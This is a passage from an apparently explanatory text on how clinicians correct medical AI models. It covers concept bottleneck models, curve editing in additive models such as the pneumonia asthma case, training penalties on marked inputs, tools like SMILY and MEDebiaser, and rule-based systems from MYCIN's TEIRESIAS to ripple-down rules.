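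Doctors can also correct a language model in conversation, which a later section covers.

### Inputs and outlines

Correcting an input is the simplest case. If a nurse types a breathing rate of 42 instead of 24, a deterioration score may be too high until someone fixes the number and the model runs again. Filling in a missing value works the same way, as when SepsisLab recalculates its forecast after a test result arrives. But clinicians can only correct inputs that the model uses. The antidepressant prototype, for example, had no input for pregnancy.

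When the input is an image, the clinician usually needs to correct what the model found in it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks for dots on skin. If the model reports dots on unmarked skin, the user can change that finding to "absent". If it misses real dots, the user can digitally enhance them until the model detects them. Enhancing the image is useful for testing a model but poorly suited to patient care, because the altered photograph no longer shows what the skin looked like.

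Many imaging systems draw outlines, which doctors use to measure tumours or plan radiotherapy. A clinician can correct an outline by clicking on points, scribbling over a missed area or drawing a box, and the system then redraws it. Some methods also retune the model to that image. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) describes a study of one interactive tool, ScribblePrompt, in which 16 imaging researchers outlined structures more efficiently than with an earlier general-purpose model. The researchers had seen the correct outlines beforehand, so the study measured how fast people can draw a known shape and did not test their judgement of where a tumour ends.

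Zhu also warns that this method cannot fix some errors. He defines a correctable set, which contains every outline the system could reach with the permitted edits in the time the clinician has left. If the set contains no acceptable outline, further edits won't help, and the system should hand the case over. An unfamiliar scanner often causes errors that a few edits can fix. Edits usually don't help when experts would draw a boundary in different places, because there is no single right outline to reach. Zhu's article is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that a system can reliably tell which errors are correctable.

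### Correcting a finding: the concept bottleneck model

A radiologist who disagrees with a diagnosis can often point to the finding that caused the error. Most image models have no finding to correct because they go straight from pixels to diagnosis. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the work into two steps. One part of the model, *g*, takes the image *x* and predicts a list of named findings, which they call concepts. Another part, *f*, takes the list and predicts the diagnosis:

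diagnosis = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The list of findings is a bottleneck because the image can affect the diagnosis only through it. If a clinician replaces a wrong finding, *f* recalculates the diagnosis from the corrected list. This would not work in a model that predicts the findings and the diagnosis side by side, because changing a finding would not change the diagnosis.

Here is an example with invented weights. A model estimates the probability of pneumonia from three findings on a chest X-ray: consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), effusion (fluid around the lung) and an enlarged heart. It gives each finding a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and adds them up:

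score = −2 + 3 × consolidation + 1 × effusion − 1 × enlarged heart

The probability of pneumonia is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)). For one patient, the model predicts 0.9 for consolidation, 0.2 for effusion and 0.3 for an enlarged heart. The score is −2 + 2.7 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.6, which gives a probability of 65%. The radiologist sees that the "consolidation" is a skin fold and sets it to 0. The score falls to −2.1 and the probability to 11%. This correction does not change the weights or the other two findings, and the model may make the same mistake with another patient's skin fold.

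Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** *f* learns from the true findings, and *g* learns separately to predict them.
- **Sequential:** *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimising the diagnosis error plus λ times the error in the findings. A small λ favours the diagnosis.

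They tested these models on a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays, each with ten findings and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. Without corrections, the concept bottleneck models graded the X-rays about as accurately as a standard model. The researchers then had a program replace predicted findings with the true ones. Correcting two findings reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate of the three once all ten findings were correct, but slightly less accurate than the other two without corrections. A designer who expects clinicians to make many corrections therefore has a reason to choose it.

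### Why a true correction can make the answer worse

In one of the joint models, with λ set to only 0.01, the error rose slightly after the program entered the true findings. Koh and colleagues attribute this to findings that had drifted from their intended meaning. Joint training can reward the model for encoding extra information in a finding's value, a problem known as leakage. For example, the model might output 0.9 for consolidation in patients who look acutely ill and 0.7 in those who do not, and *f* would learn to use the difference. A radiologist who changes either value to 1 corrects the finding but removes the extra information that *f* relied on.

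A finding can also be missing from the list. If the shadow is an old scar and the list has no entry for scars, the radiologist can mark consolidation as absent but cannot enter the scar. Koh and colleagues suggest a side channel that carries information directly from the image to the diagnosis, which could make up for an incomplete list. But the side channel may respond to the same shadow, so the score for the diagnosis could stay high after the radiologist has corrected the finding.

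Even with a complete list and no leakage, correcting only some of the errors can make the output worse, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the invented model above predicts 0.2 for consolidation, which is present, and 0.9 for effusion, which is not. With no enlarged heart, the model's predicted probability of pneumonia is 38%. Correcting only the effusion lowers it to 20%, which is further from the truth. Correcting the consolidation as well raises it to 73%.

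Developers might respond by training models to avoid harmful corrections. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show how that can go wrong. They separate the harm that corrections cause, *H*, from the useful gain, *G*, and measure both as changes in a prediction error that penalises confident mistakes heavily:

error after correction = error before correction + *H* − *G*

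Suppose two models start with an average error of 0.50 (these numbers are also invented). In model A, corrections cause 0.05 of harm and 0.15 of gain, so the error falls to 0.40. In model B, they cause 0.02 of harm and 0.06 of gain, so it falls only to 0.46. Corrections cause less harm in model B, but it also makes less use of what the clinician knows. Harm alone is therefore not enough to compare the models, because it would be zero for a model that ignored every correction.

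Lai and colleagues found this pattern in three sets of breast ultrasound images, for which experts had recorded six kinds of finding, such as the shape of a lump's margin. They trained some models to minimise the average error across possible corrections and others to minimise the worst error. Corrections did less harm to the worst-case models' predictions in all 21 comparisons, but they also helped less, and the lost benefit outweighed the reduced harm, so the corrected predictions were worse than those of the average-error models. Because both kinds of model started from the same uncorrected predictions, the comparison shows how they respond to corrections, not which is the better diagnostic system overall. A developer who reports only how rarely corrections backfire therefore omits how much they help.

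### Medical tests with perfect corrections

Most medical tests of these models use a program to enter the right answers, as Koh and colleagues did. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong finding and kept the diagnostic part of the model fixed. The area under the curve rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The benefit varies greatly between tasks, and even perfect corrections barely helped for breast masses. As the paper notes, the test assumes someone already knows which findings are wrong, but a radiologist would have to look for them.

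*NeRD* (2026) tests a model that writes out its findings on a skin lesion and then a diagnosis. The researchers replaced the wrong statements in 73 misdiagnosed cases, an average of 2.26 per case, and had the model generate the diagnosis again. Accuracy across the whole test set rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, but the corrections fixed only about a quarter of the model's wrong diagnoses. The test also left out every case the model had first diagnosed correctly, so it could not detect corrections that would have made a correct diagnosis wrong.

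*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports that the area under the curve fell from 86.67% to 70.21% when researchers set nearly all the confidently detected findings to zero. This shows that the diagnosis depended on the findings, which is necessary for corrections to work, but the researchers did not test whether correcting the findings would improve the diagnosis.

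According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), corrections do not consistently improve performance on medical images that differ from the training data, such as those from another hospital. Clinicians may need corrections most for these images.

### What happens when people make the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin lesions as melanoma or a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model provided a second opinion and showed 22 findings, each with a slider from absent to present. Moving a slider immediately updated the model's answer. The model was right on 70% of the images.

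Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes. The changes generally made the findings more accurate, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who used the sliders were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who did not, a difference too small to mean anything in a group of 12. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave weight to different findings than the doctors did. A doctor can correct the findings that matter most to a dermatologist and see no change because the model hardly uses them.

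Larger studies have tested only people without medical training. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues had 363 people sort emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and 342 people tell two species of sparrow apart. They randomly assigned participants to work alone, with the model's answer, with its answer and six findings, or with findings they could change.

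On average, people who could change the findings were barely more accurate than people who could only see them. Accuracy was 83% in both groups for emails, and 83% against 82% for birds. About a third of those who could make corrections never made one. For birds, people were right more often on the images where they changed a finding (88%) than where they did not (79%), but there was no such benefit for emails. Bogani and colleagues think corrections help when the task feels difficult and the findings are easy to identify. A striped chest is easier to agree on than a sense of urgency in an email. By the same reasoning, "effusion present" should be a better candidate for correction than "margin slightly irregular". But the people who made corrections may have been more careful, and no comparable trial has tested clinicians.

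Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the 93 slider changes in their study as adjustments, because the doctor moved a slider only partway or moved the same one repeatedly. Many of these doctors were probably finding out what the model would do rather than fixing errors.

### Refining a search for similar patients

Pathologists used corrections in this way in an earlier study, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019). When pathologists are unsure about a tissue sample, they often look for similar samples with a known diagnosis. But which samples count as similar depends on the pathologist's question. A search may return images with the same inflammation around a gland when the pathologist cares about the gland's shape.

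The researchers built a search tool called SMILY. A neural network converts each image into 128 numbers, which act as coordinates, so that images that look alike lie close together. The tool shows the stored images nearest to the patient's. Pathologists can change the search in three ways:

1. **By region.** The pathologist draws a box around the important part of the image, and SMILY searches with that part alone.
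2. **By example.** The pathologist picks useful results, and SMILY averages their coordinates and searches from there, ignoring the original image.
3. **By concept.** The pathologist moves a slider for a feature such as fused glands, and SMILY shifts the search towards images with more or less of it.

To build a slider, pathologists label images that contain the feature. A simple classifier then finds the boundary that best separates these images from others, and the direction at right angles to that boundary becomes the feature's direction, *V*. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one learned from the full set. Setting the slider to +0.5 moves the search from the patient's coordinates, *q*, to *q* + 0.5*V*. Like the other tools, the slider does not change the network.

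Cai and colleagues first checked that the tools worked. Pathologists rated on a seven-point scale how strongly the desired feature appeared in the search results, without knowing which results had been refined. Refinement raised the average rating from 2.8 to 5.3 with regions, 2.8 to 4.6 with examples, and 2.6 to 5.4 with sliders. The fused-glands slider sometimes brought up harmless tissue with small dots that looked like fused glands.

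Twelve other pathologists then assessed six prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary list of similar images. The researchers chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed.

| Measure (1–7) | Ordinary list | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
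| Willingness to use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. They trusted it more, but the study found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy or confidence and was too small to detect a subtle one.

Pathologists also used the tools to investigate the search itself. When an unexpected image appeared, they could not tell whether the algorithm had made an error or had picked up something they had missed. One pathologist kept seeing a precancerous change in the results and began to doubt their own reading. To check, pathologists cropped out the structure they suspected of misleading the search and repeated the search, a test that a heat map does not allow. If the odd results disappeared, that structure had probably caused them.

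The same tools can mislead, because someone who picks examples of a moderate cancer will get more images of moderate cancer, whatever the patient has. Pathologists felt reassured when each refinement brought up more images with the diagnosis they suspected, though one participant worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search. Cai and colleagues suggest that the system could point out refinements the user has not tried, or show when a change has strengthened the evidence for a diagnosis the user is not considering.

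### What the screen should show after a correction

General design guidance treats correcting and dismissing an output as separate needs. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines. Guideline 8, "support efficient dismissal", is meant to let people easily ignore or close a service they do not want. Guideline 9, "support efficient correction", is meant to let them easily edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. Epic's sepsis tool did badly on both guidelines because staff could neither ignore an alert nor correct the score behind it.

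Forty-nine design practitioners tested the guidelines on 20 consumer products, such as navigation apps and voice assistants, and found them relevant to every type of product. None of the products was medical, and Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* cautions against using the guidelines as a simple checklist. A clinical system may need to make dismissal slightly harder, for instance by asking for a reason before it closes an alert about a dangerous drug combination.

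After a correction, the screen should show the old and new values together. In the pneumonia example, these would be 0.9 and 0 for consolidation, and 65% and 11% for the probability of pneumonia. If the diagnosis did not change, the screen should indicate this, because the clinician may otherwise assume that the model has taken the correction into account. For an outline, the screen should mark every part that changed, since Zhu notes that an edit can affect more than the place the clinician touched.

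The screen should also show whom the correction affects. Using early versions of the guidelines, several of Amershi and colleagues' own evaluators mistook a general setting for a correction of a single output. A doctor who marks a skin fold as "not consolidation" could easily believe that the model will now recognise skin folds. A label such as "this patient only" would prevent that. If the hospital also keeps corrections to retrain the model, the label should include that. Correcting a blood pressure in the health record has a wider effect, because every other tool that reads the record will use the new value.

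Clinicians need to be able to undo a correction. The doctors in Furby and colleagues' study moved sliders back to about where they had started in 11 of their 93 changes, and pathologists using SMILY often went back when a refinement "went a little too far". Undo should restore both the original finding and the original output. It should also work on one correction at a time, so that a clinician who has corrected three findings and doubts one correction can undo it without losing the other two.

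## Letting clinicians change the model

To stop an error from recurring with later patients, someone has to change the model itself. Clinicians can do this by editing a model they can read, or by marking what a model should not have relied on so that developers can retrain it. (Experts can also write rules that override a model, which the next section covers.)

### A model made of curves

A generalized additive model has one curve for each input. A patient's score is the sum of one value from each curve, plus a baseline:

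score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

The baseline, β₀, is the same for everyone. If *x*₁ is the patient's age, *f*₁(*x*₁) is the number of points this age adds to or subtracts from the score. For an outcome such as death, the score converts to a probability as in the earlier pneumonia example. The curves can take any shape, so both a low and a high temperature can raise the risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer.

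The curves here are the model itself, whereas a SHAP chart describes a model that the clinician cannot see. A clinician who lowers part of a curve by 0.2 knows that the score of every patient in that range will fall by 0.2.

Readable models can be as accurate as less readable ones, despite their reputation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compared several kinds of model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The area under the curve was 0.857 for a readable additive model with ten paired terms, 0.846 for a random forest (a large ensemble of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small, and they come from one task.

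### How asthma came to look protective

Those records came from a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program, which learned simple rules from the data, produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

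Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked about the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The rule was therefore right about patients who had received prompt, intensive treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who should get that treatment would have sent people with asthma home.

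The researchers knew ways to repair the neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma input, but they abandoned the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could change its weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive.

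The additive model learned the same pattern two decades later. Its curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed editing both curves if further investigation confirmed this.

They describe two repairs for asthma. An editor can set the curve to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the score, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. Here is what each repair would do to one patient's score, with invented numbers:

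| | Original curve | Set to zero | Redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Fast breathing | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Asthma | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Score | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Probability of death | 20% | 27% | 35% |

If the hospital admitted patients with a risk above 25%, either repair would change this patient's care. Setting the curve to zero is the more cautious choice because it requires only a judgement that the data are misleading about asthma. Redrawing the curve requires someone to choose a number that does not come from the data.

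Setting the curve to zero also slightly lowers the scores of patients without asthma, because developers shift each curve so that its values average zero across the training patients. If having asthma subtracts points, not having it must add a few, and setting the curve to zero removes those too.

### What physicians changed with GAM Changer

Editing a curve used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, which lets people edit an additive model in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, level it, replace it with a straight line or remove its effect. Another tool uses isotonic regression to replace the selected part with the rising curve that differs least from the original.

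Two physicians on the research team tried changing a model. One had trained a model on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict who should be treated for sepsis. The model used age, temperature, other vital signs and words from the recorded reason for the visit. The physician edited it during a video call, after discussing the changes with three researchers.

The predicted risk on the temperature curve peaked near 96°F (about 35.6°C). A low temperature can be a sign of sepsis, but the physician knew of no reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, so they smoothed out the peak. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, possibly because doctors had delayed treatment to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician levelled the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my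 mind is deeply safer," the physician said, adding that it would be a catastrophe if a child died because of such a dip.

The blood-pressure curve fell at the lowest readings, although very low pressure is a warning sign, so the physician raised that part of the curve. Many of those readings were probably measurement errors, since only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had a pressure more than 20 points below normal for their age. The edit could therefore cause false alarms, which the physician preferred to missed cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that the preference would differ in prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger.

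The team also rejected an edit that would have made predicted risk follow a straight line as children's breathing rose above the normal rate. The line would have removed fluctuations in the predicted risk, but also a flat stretch at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who do not need sepsis treatment. The physician chose the rising-curve tool instead because it kept most of that stretch.

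A researcher edited the pneumonia model after discussing the changes with a physician. The edits set the asthma effect to zero, smoothed a sudden rise in predicted risk between ages 86 and 87, and raised the predicted risk for people over 100, whom the model had scored like people 30 years younger.

These examples show that physicians can find and fix odd patterns once they can see them, but not that the edited models lead to better care. Both physicians belonged to the team that built the tool, and the team judged the edits mainly by whether the new curves made clinical sense. Wang and colleagues said that a large hospital would use an adapted version of the sepsis model, but reported no results from its use. Editing also does not fix a flaw in that model's training data, which recorded whether a child was treated for sepsis and so counted a child whose doctors missed the disease as not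 having it.

### Marking what a model should not rely on

A neural network has no curves to redraw. A clinician can still point to something that should not affect the answer, such as a monitoring lead taped to a patient's chest. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found a way to use these marks in training. Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and they added a penalty to it:

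loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ(*A* × gradient)² + λ₂ × Σθ²

The prediction error is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. It is the only term that rewards correct answers.

The middle term penalizes the network for relying on inputs that the clinician has marked as irrelevant. *A* is 1 for those inputs and 0 for all others. The gradient measures how much the network's output (strictly, the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the possible answers) would change if an input changed slightly. The penalty uses the sum of squared gradients for the marked inputs, so a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.5 adds 0.25 to that sum, and one with a gradient of 0.1 adds only 0.01. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty's weight, λ₁, so that the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. In most of their experiments, λ₁ was 1,000.

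The last term is λ₂ times the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ. It is a standard way to discourage extreme weights and does not depend on the clinician's marks.

The method asks people to mark irrelevant inputs because it is hard to say how large the gradient of a relevant one should be. When a network is already confident, a small change to even an important input may barely affect its answer. Ross and colleagues penalise the network for using marked inputs instead of deleting them, because people's marks may be imprecise. If a clinician accidentally marks part of a tumour along with the lead beside it, the network can still use that part of the tumour, although it is penalised for doing so.

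They tested the method on tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule. The switch took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every round of training included marked examples. With moderate penalties, the network used a mixture of both rules.

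In another test, the researchers added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade indicated the digit. The network was 99.6% accurate in training but only 55% accurate on new images, where the shade was random. The researchers overcame the problem by penalising the network for using the square. A hospital would have the same problem if, for example, one X-ray machine printed a distinctive label on its images and staff used that machine mostly for the sickest patients.

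The penalty discourages a network from relying on one reason but doesn't determine what it relies on instead. In the experiment with coloured images, the alternative rule was also correct. But a network that stops using the printed label might learn to recognise either the disease or the position of the patient's arms. For cases where nobody knows which reasons are right, Ross and colleagues suggest training several networks in turn, penalising each for relying on what the earlier ones used, and asking an expert to choose among them.

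### MEDebiaser: outlining where the model should look

*MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) puts a related method into a tool for doctors. The tool is for models that detect several conditions in the same image. These models often learn rare conditions badly, and they confuse conditions that tend to occur together.

MEDebiaser shows the doctor a heat map for each condition. If the map highlights the wrong area, the doctor outlines the right one, and the system retrains the model on the outlined images. The loss combines the prediction error with the average squared difference between the heat map and the outline. Ross and colleagues' penalty only discourages the use of marked areas, whereas the squared-difference term also encourages the model to use the area the doctor chose. To save the doctor's time, MEDebiaser can rank images by how wrong the prediction was, how scattered the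 heat map is, or how often the condition appears with others.

The researchers tested the method on about a tenth of a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors outlined the relevant areas in 100 images chosen for pleural thickening, a rare finding in the lining of the lung. The researchers then retrained the model on those images, once with the outlines and once without.

| Pleural thickening | Before retraining | Retrained without outlines | Retrained with outlines |
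|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.675 |
| Flagged images that have it | 12.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Cases found | 30.6% | 32.0% | 37.5% |

The outlines helped more than the extra training alone. The number and choice of images also mattered. The area under the curve reached only 0.620 with 50 outlined images of pleural thickening, and 0.631 with 100 images chosen at random. Even the best model missed more than 60% of cases, and 84% of the images it flagged did not show pleural thickening. The test set contained only about 1,100 X-rays, few of them with this finding, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

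Six ear, nose and throat specialists, each paired with an engineer, then used MEDebiaser on a dataset of 3,084 images from inside the ear, with seven labels. Each doctor marked 18 to 49 labels over three to five rounds of retraining and spent 6 to 19 minutes on the marking.

On a seven-point scale, the doctors rated the system 5.67 on average for improving the model's handling of rare labels, and the engineers rated it 4.83. Several doctors noticed that the heat maps moved closer to the right place after each round. In one image, the colour gradually came to cover a strand of hair in the ear. Two engineers saw only minor changes in the accuracy figures and attributed this to the small number of marked images. A doctor who sees only the heat maps could easily overestimate what the corrections have achieved, because the loss directly rewards moving the colour.

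The doctors also differed in how much work they were willing to do. One drew rough outlines and finished quickly, saying that AI was already powerful enough to handle the task. Another placed the points carefully and found the thought of doing this for a large dataset exhausting. A hospital that relies on doctors' outlines will therefore get uneven quality unless it sets a standard.

### Principles for correcting a model

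Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, set out general principles for this kind of exchange. In explanatory debugging, the system shows the reasons for its prediction, and the user corrects those reasons. The explanation should be accurate and complete, but not so long that it overwhelms the user. The principles for corrections are:

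- **Actionable:** people should be able to make a correction in the explanation itself.
- **Reversible:** people should be able to undo a change that makes the predictions worse.
- **Always honoured:** the system should act on every correction, because people stop giving feedback that seems to have no effect.
- **Incremental:** people should see what each small change did before they make another.

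GAM Changer follows most of these principles. Users edit the same curve that explains the model, can undo any edit, and see the accuracy figures change as they work. The tool also keeps a dated history where users can record their reasons, and it requires them to review every edit before saving the model.

Acting on every correction is harder in a hospital, where an untested edit could harm patients. A system could apply the edit to a draft copy of the model and immediately list the past patients for whom the model's output would change. The clinician would then see the edit's effect without changing the model in use on the ward.

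Kulesza and colleagues tested their principles by giving 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to teach a program to sort messages about hockey and baseball. One group of 37 could only label whole messages. The other 40 people could also see which words the program used, add or remove words, and change how much each word counted. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed messages and false matches, the second group's programs scored 0.85 and the first group's 0.77. The second group also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the program, and labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the first group.

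The result reversed when the researchers rebuilt the programs to use every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The group that had only labelled messages then scored 0.94, against 0.87 for the group that could correct the reasons, so plain labelling worked better with enough labelled examples and a richer model. Sorting messages is very different from clinical work, but this suggests that doctors' time is best spent on reasons when a condition is rare and labelled cases are scarce, as with pleural thickening. For common conditions, doctors may improve the model more by adding diagnoses than by adding outlines.

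### What to check before keeping an edit

Experienced people can disagree about whether a pattern needs editing. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have little experience of repaying it. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One kept it, and another wanted to ask a finance expert. One participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". An edit to a clinical model therefore needs a written reason and a second reviewer who knows the relevant medicine.

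**An edit may remove a real signal.** People who live past 100 may be unusually robust, in which case the pneumonia model was right to give them a lower risk. Overall accuracy is a poor test because the edit affects so few patients. Raising the curve for these patients reduced overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but it made the model wrongly classify two of the 28 affected patients as likely to die. A disproportionate number of the 28 were women, because women live longer. Editors should measure the effect on the patients whose scores change, and look at who those patients are. If the pattern is based on few cases, they can also train the model on a different sample and see whether the pattern returns.

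Testing the edited model on past patients cannot show whether the asthma edit is correct. Patients with asthma in the test set also received intensive care, so the original curve will probably predict their deaths better than the corrected one, and the right edit may look like a mistake. Editors need evidence from outside the model about why the pattern exists, such as records of how quickly patients with asthma reached intensive care. They also need to consider how the hospital will use the score, because the original curve would be reasonable in a model that predicts deaths among patients who are already receiving that care.

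**An edit may fit only one hospital.** The dip in the children's temperature curve may have come from local doctors' habit of waiting for fever drugs to work. At a hospital where doctors treat immediately, there may be no dip to repair. The physician's preference for false alarms also depends on having enough staff to respond to them. Before another hospital adopts an edited model, it should compare the original and edited versions on its own recent patients and check whether the reason recorded for each edit applies to its own staffing and treatment habits.

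**The error may move to a correlated input.** Many people with asthma also wheeze or have chronic lung disease. If developers delete the asthma input and retrain the model, the curves for these other inputs can absorb the false benefit. Caruana and colleagues note that curves change in this way when an input is added or removed and the model is retrained. Editing the asthma curve without retraining leaves the other curves unchanged, but they may already contain part of the error. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.4 from the score and chronic lung disease subtracts 0.2. If developers set only the asthma curve to zero, the score for a patient with both conditions is still at least 0.2 too low.

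GAM Changer helps editors look for this problem by listing the inputs whose values are most unusual among the affected patients. Editors should inspect the curves for those inputs too, and recheck every curve after any retraining. They should also compare the average predicted risk of patients with and without asthma, since that difference will show a false benefit no matter which curve it comes from.

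For an image model, looking at the new heat maps is not enough, especially if training used heat maps as the target. A stronger check is to change the marked feature and see whether the prediction changes. Developers could cover the printed label on a set of X-rays, or swap labels between images, and run the model again. They should then test the model on new images for every condition it detects, because retraining for one condition can change the results for the others. Shi and colleagues would have engineers test each retrained model on images kept out of training before anyone uses it more widely. (A later section covers who approves and releases the changed model.)

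## Capturing what experts know

Editing a curve changes how a model uses an input it already has. Much of what an experienced clinician knows does not correspond to any input and is hard to collect.

Some of what experts know is tacit, meaning they use it but can't put it into words. A senior nurse may see at a glance that a child is seriously ill but struggle to list the signs she noticed. Other knowledge comes to mind only when a case calls for it. A pathologist who tries to write down every rule for reading thyroid tests will forget many of the exceptions, but will recognise one when it turns up on a report.

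Some facts about a patient never reach the medical record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) gives the example of blood thinners, which can make internal bleeding worse. If a patient has rarely seen a doctor before, the record may not list the drug, and the emergency physician learns about it by asking.

Even the facts in a record may need an expert to interpret them. *When Performance is not Enough* (Roller, Budde and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built to predict infections in about 1,500 kidney-transplant patients. Staff had stopped using some of the database's fields, and laboratories had changed their units and methods over the years, so the researchers needed clinical knowledge to clean the data. They also found that the number of laboratory values was a good warning sign. A physician would more likely say that some values looked borderline and called for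 further tests. The model could use the number of values, which reflected the doctors' suspicion, but not the reason for that suspicion.

### TEIRESIAS and MYCIN's rules

The first medical expert systems relied on rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Randall Davis built a companion program, TEIRESIAS, so that physicians could correct the rules themselves.

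The physician ran MYCIN on a case and looked for a mistake in its conclusion. TEIRESIAS then traced the conclusion back through the rules behind it, showing each one in English, until the physician found a faulty rule or noticed that one was missing. The physician typed the correction in simple English. TEIRESIAS translated it into MYCIN's code and displayed its interpretation for approval.

TEIRESIAS also compared the new rule with existing rules of the same kind. For example, most rules that used the site of a culture to identify an organism might also depend on how the organism had entered the body. If the new rule did not, TEIRESIAS would point out the omission. MYCIN then ran the case again to show whether the repair had worked.

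TEIRESIAS gave the physician a specific mistake by MYCIN to respond to, which is easier than reciting everything one knows. But a new rule applied to every patient who met its conditions, so a correction for one patient could cause a wrong conclusion for another, and rerunning the original case could not reveal that error. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so TEIRESIAS did not have to keep a working system accurate for years.

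### Ripple-down rules

*Ripple down rules* describes a method that limits such side effects by using knowledge only in the context in which the expert supplied it. A new rule becomes an exception to the rule that gave the wrong conclusion, and the program checks the exception only when that earlier rule applies.

The best-known early system of this kind was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System. It added comments to laboratory reports to help doctors interpret the results. Corrections in a ripple-down system work like this:

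1. The pathologist reads a report and rejects the program's comment.
2. The program shows the report beside the stored case for which someone wrote the faulty rule, and lists the differences.
3. The pathologist chooses a difference that justifies another comment, and writes that comment.
4. The program adds the exception and stores the new case with it.

The chosen feature has to be absent from the stored case, so the earlier patient's comment cannot change.

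Here is an invented example with three rules. TSH is the hormone that makes the thyroid gland work harder, and T4, or thyroxine, is a hormone the gland produces. A high TSH with a low T4 usually means that the thyroid is underactive. A pathologist sees this pattern in Anna's results and writes rule 1, which adds the comment "underactive thyroid".

Ben's results show the same pattern, but he already takes thyroxine tablets. His doctor knows about his thyroid problem and needs to know whether the dose is right. The program lists two differences between the cases: Ben takes thyroxine, and he is 71 while Anna is 40. The pathologist chooses the first difference and writes rule 2 as an exception to rule 1.

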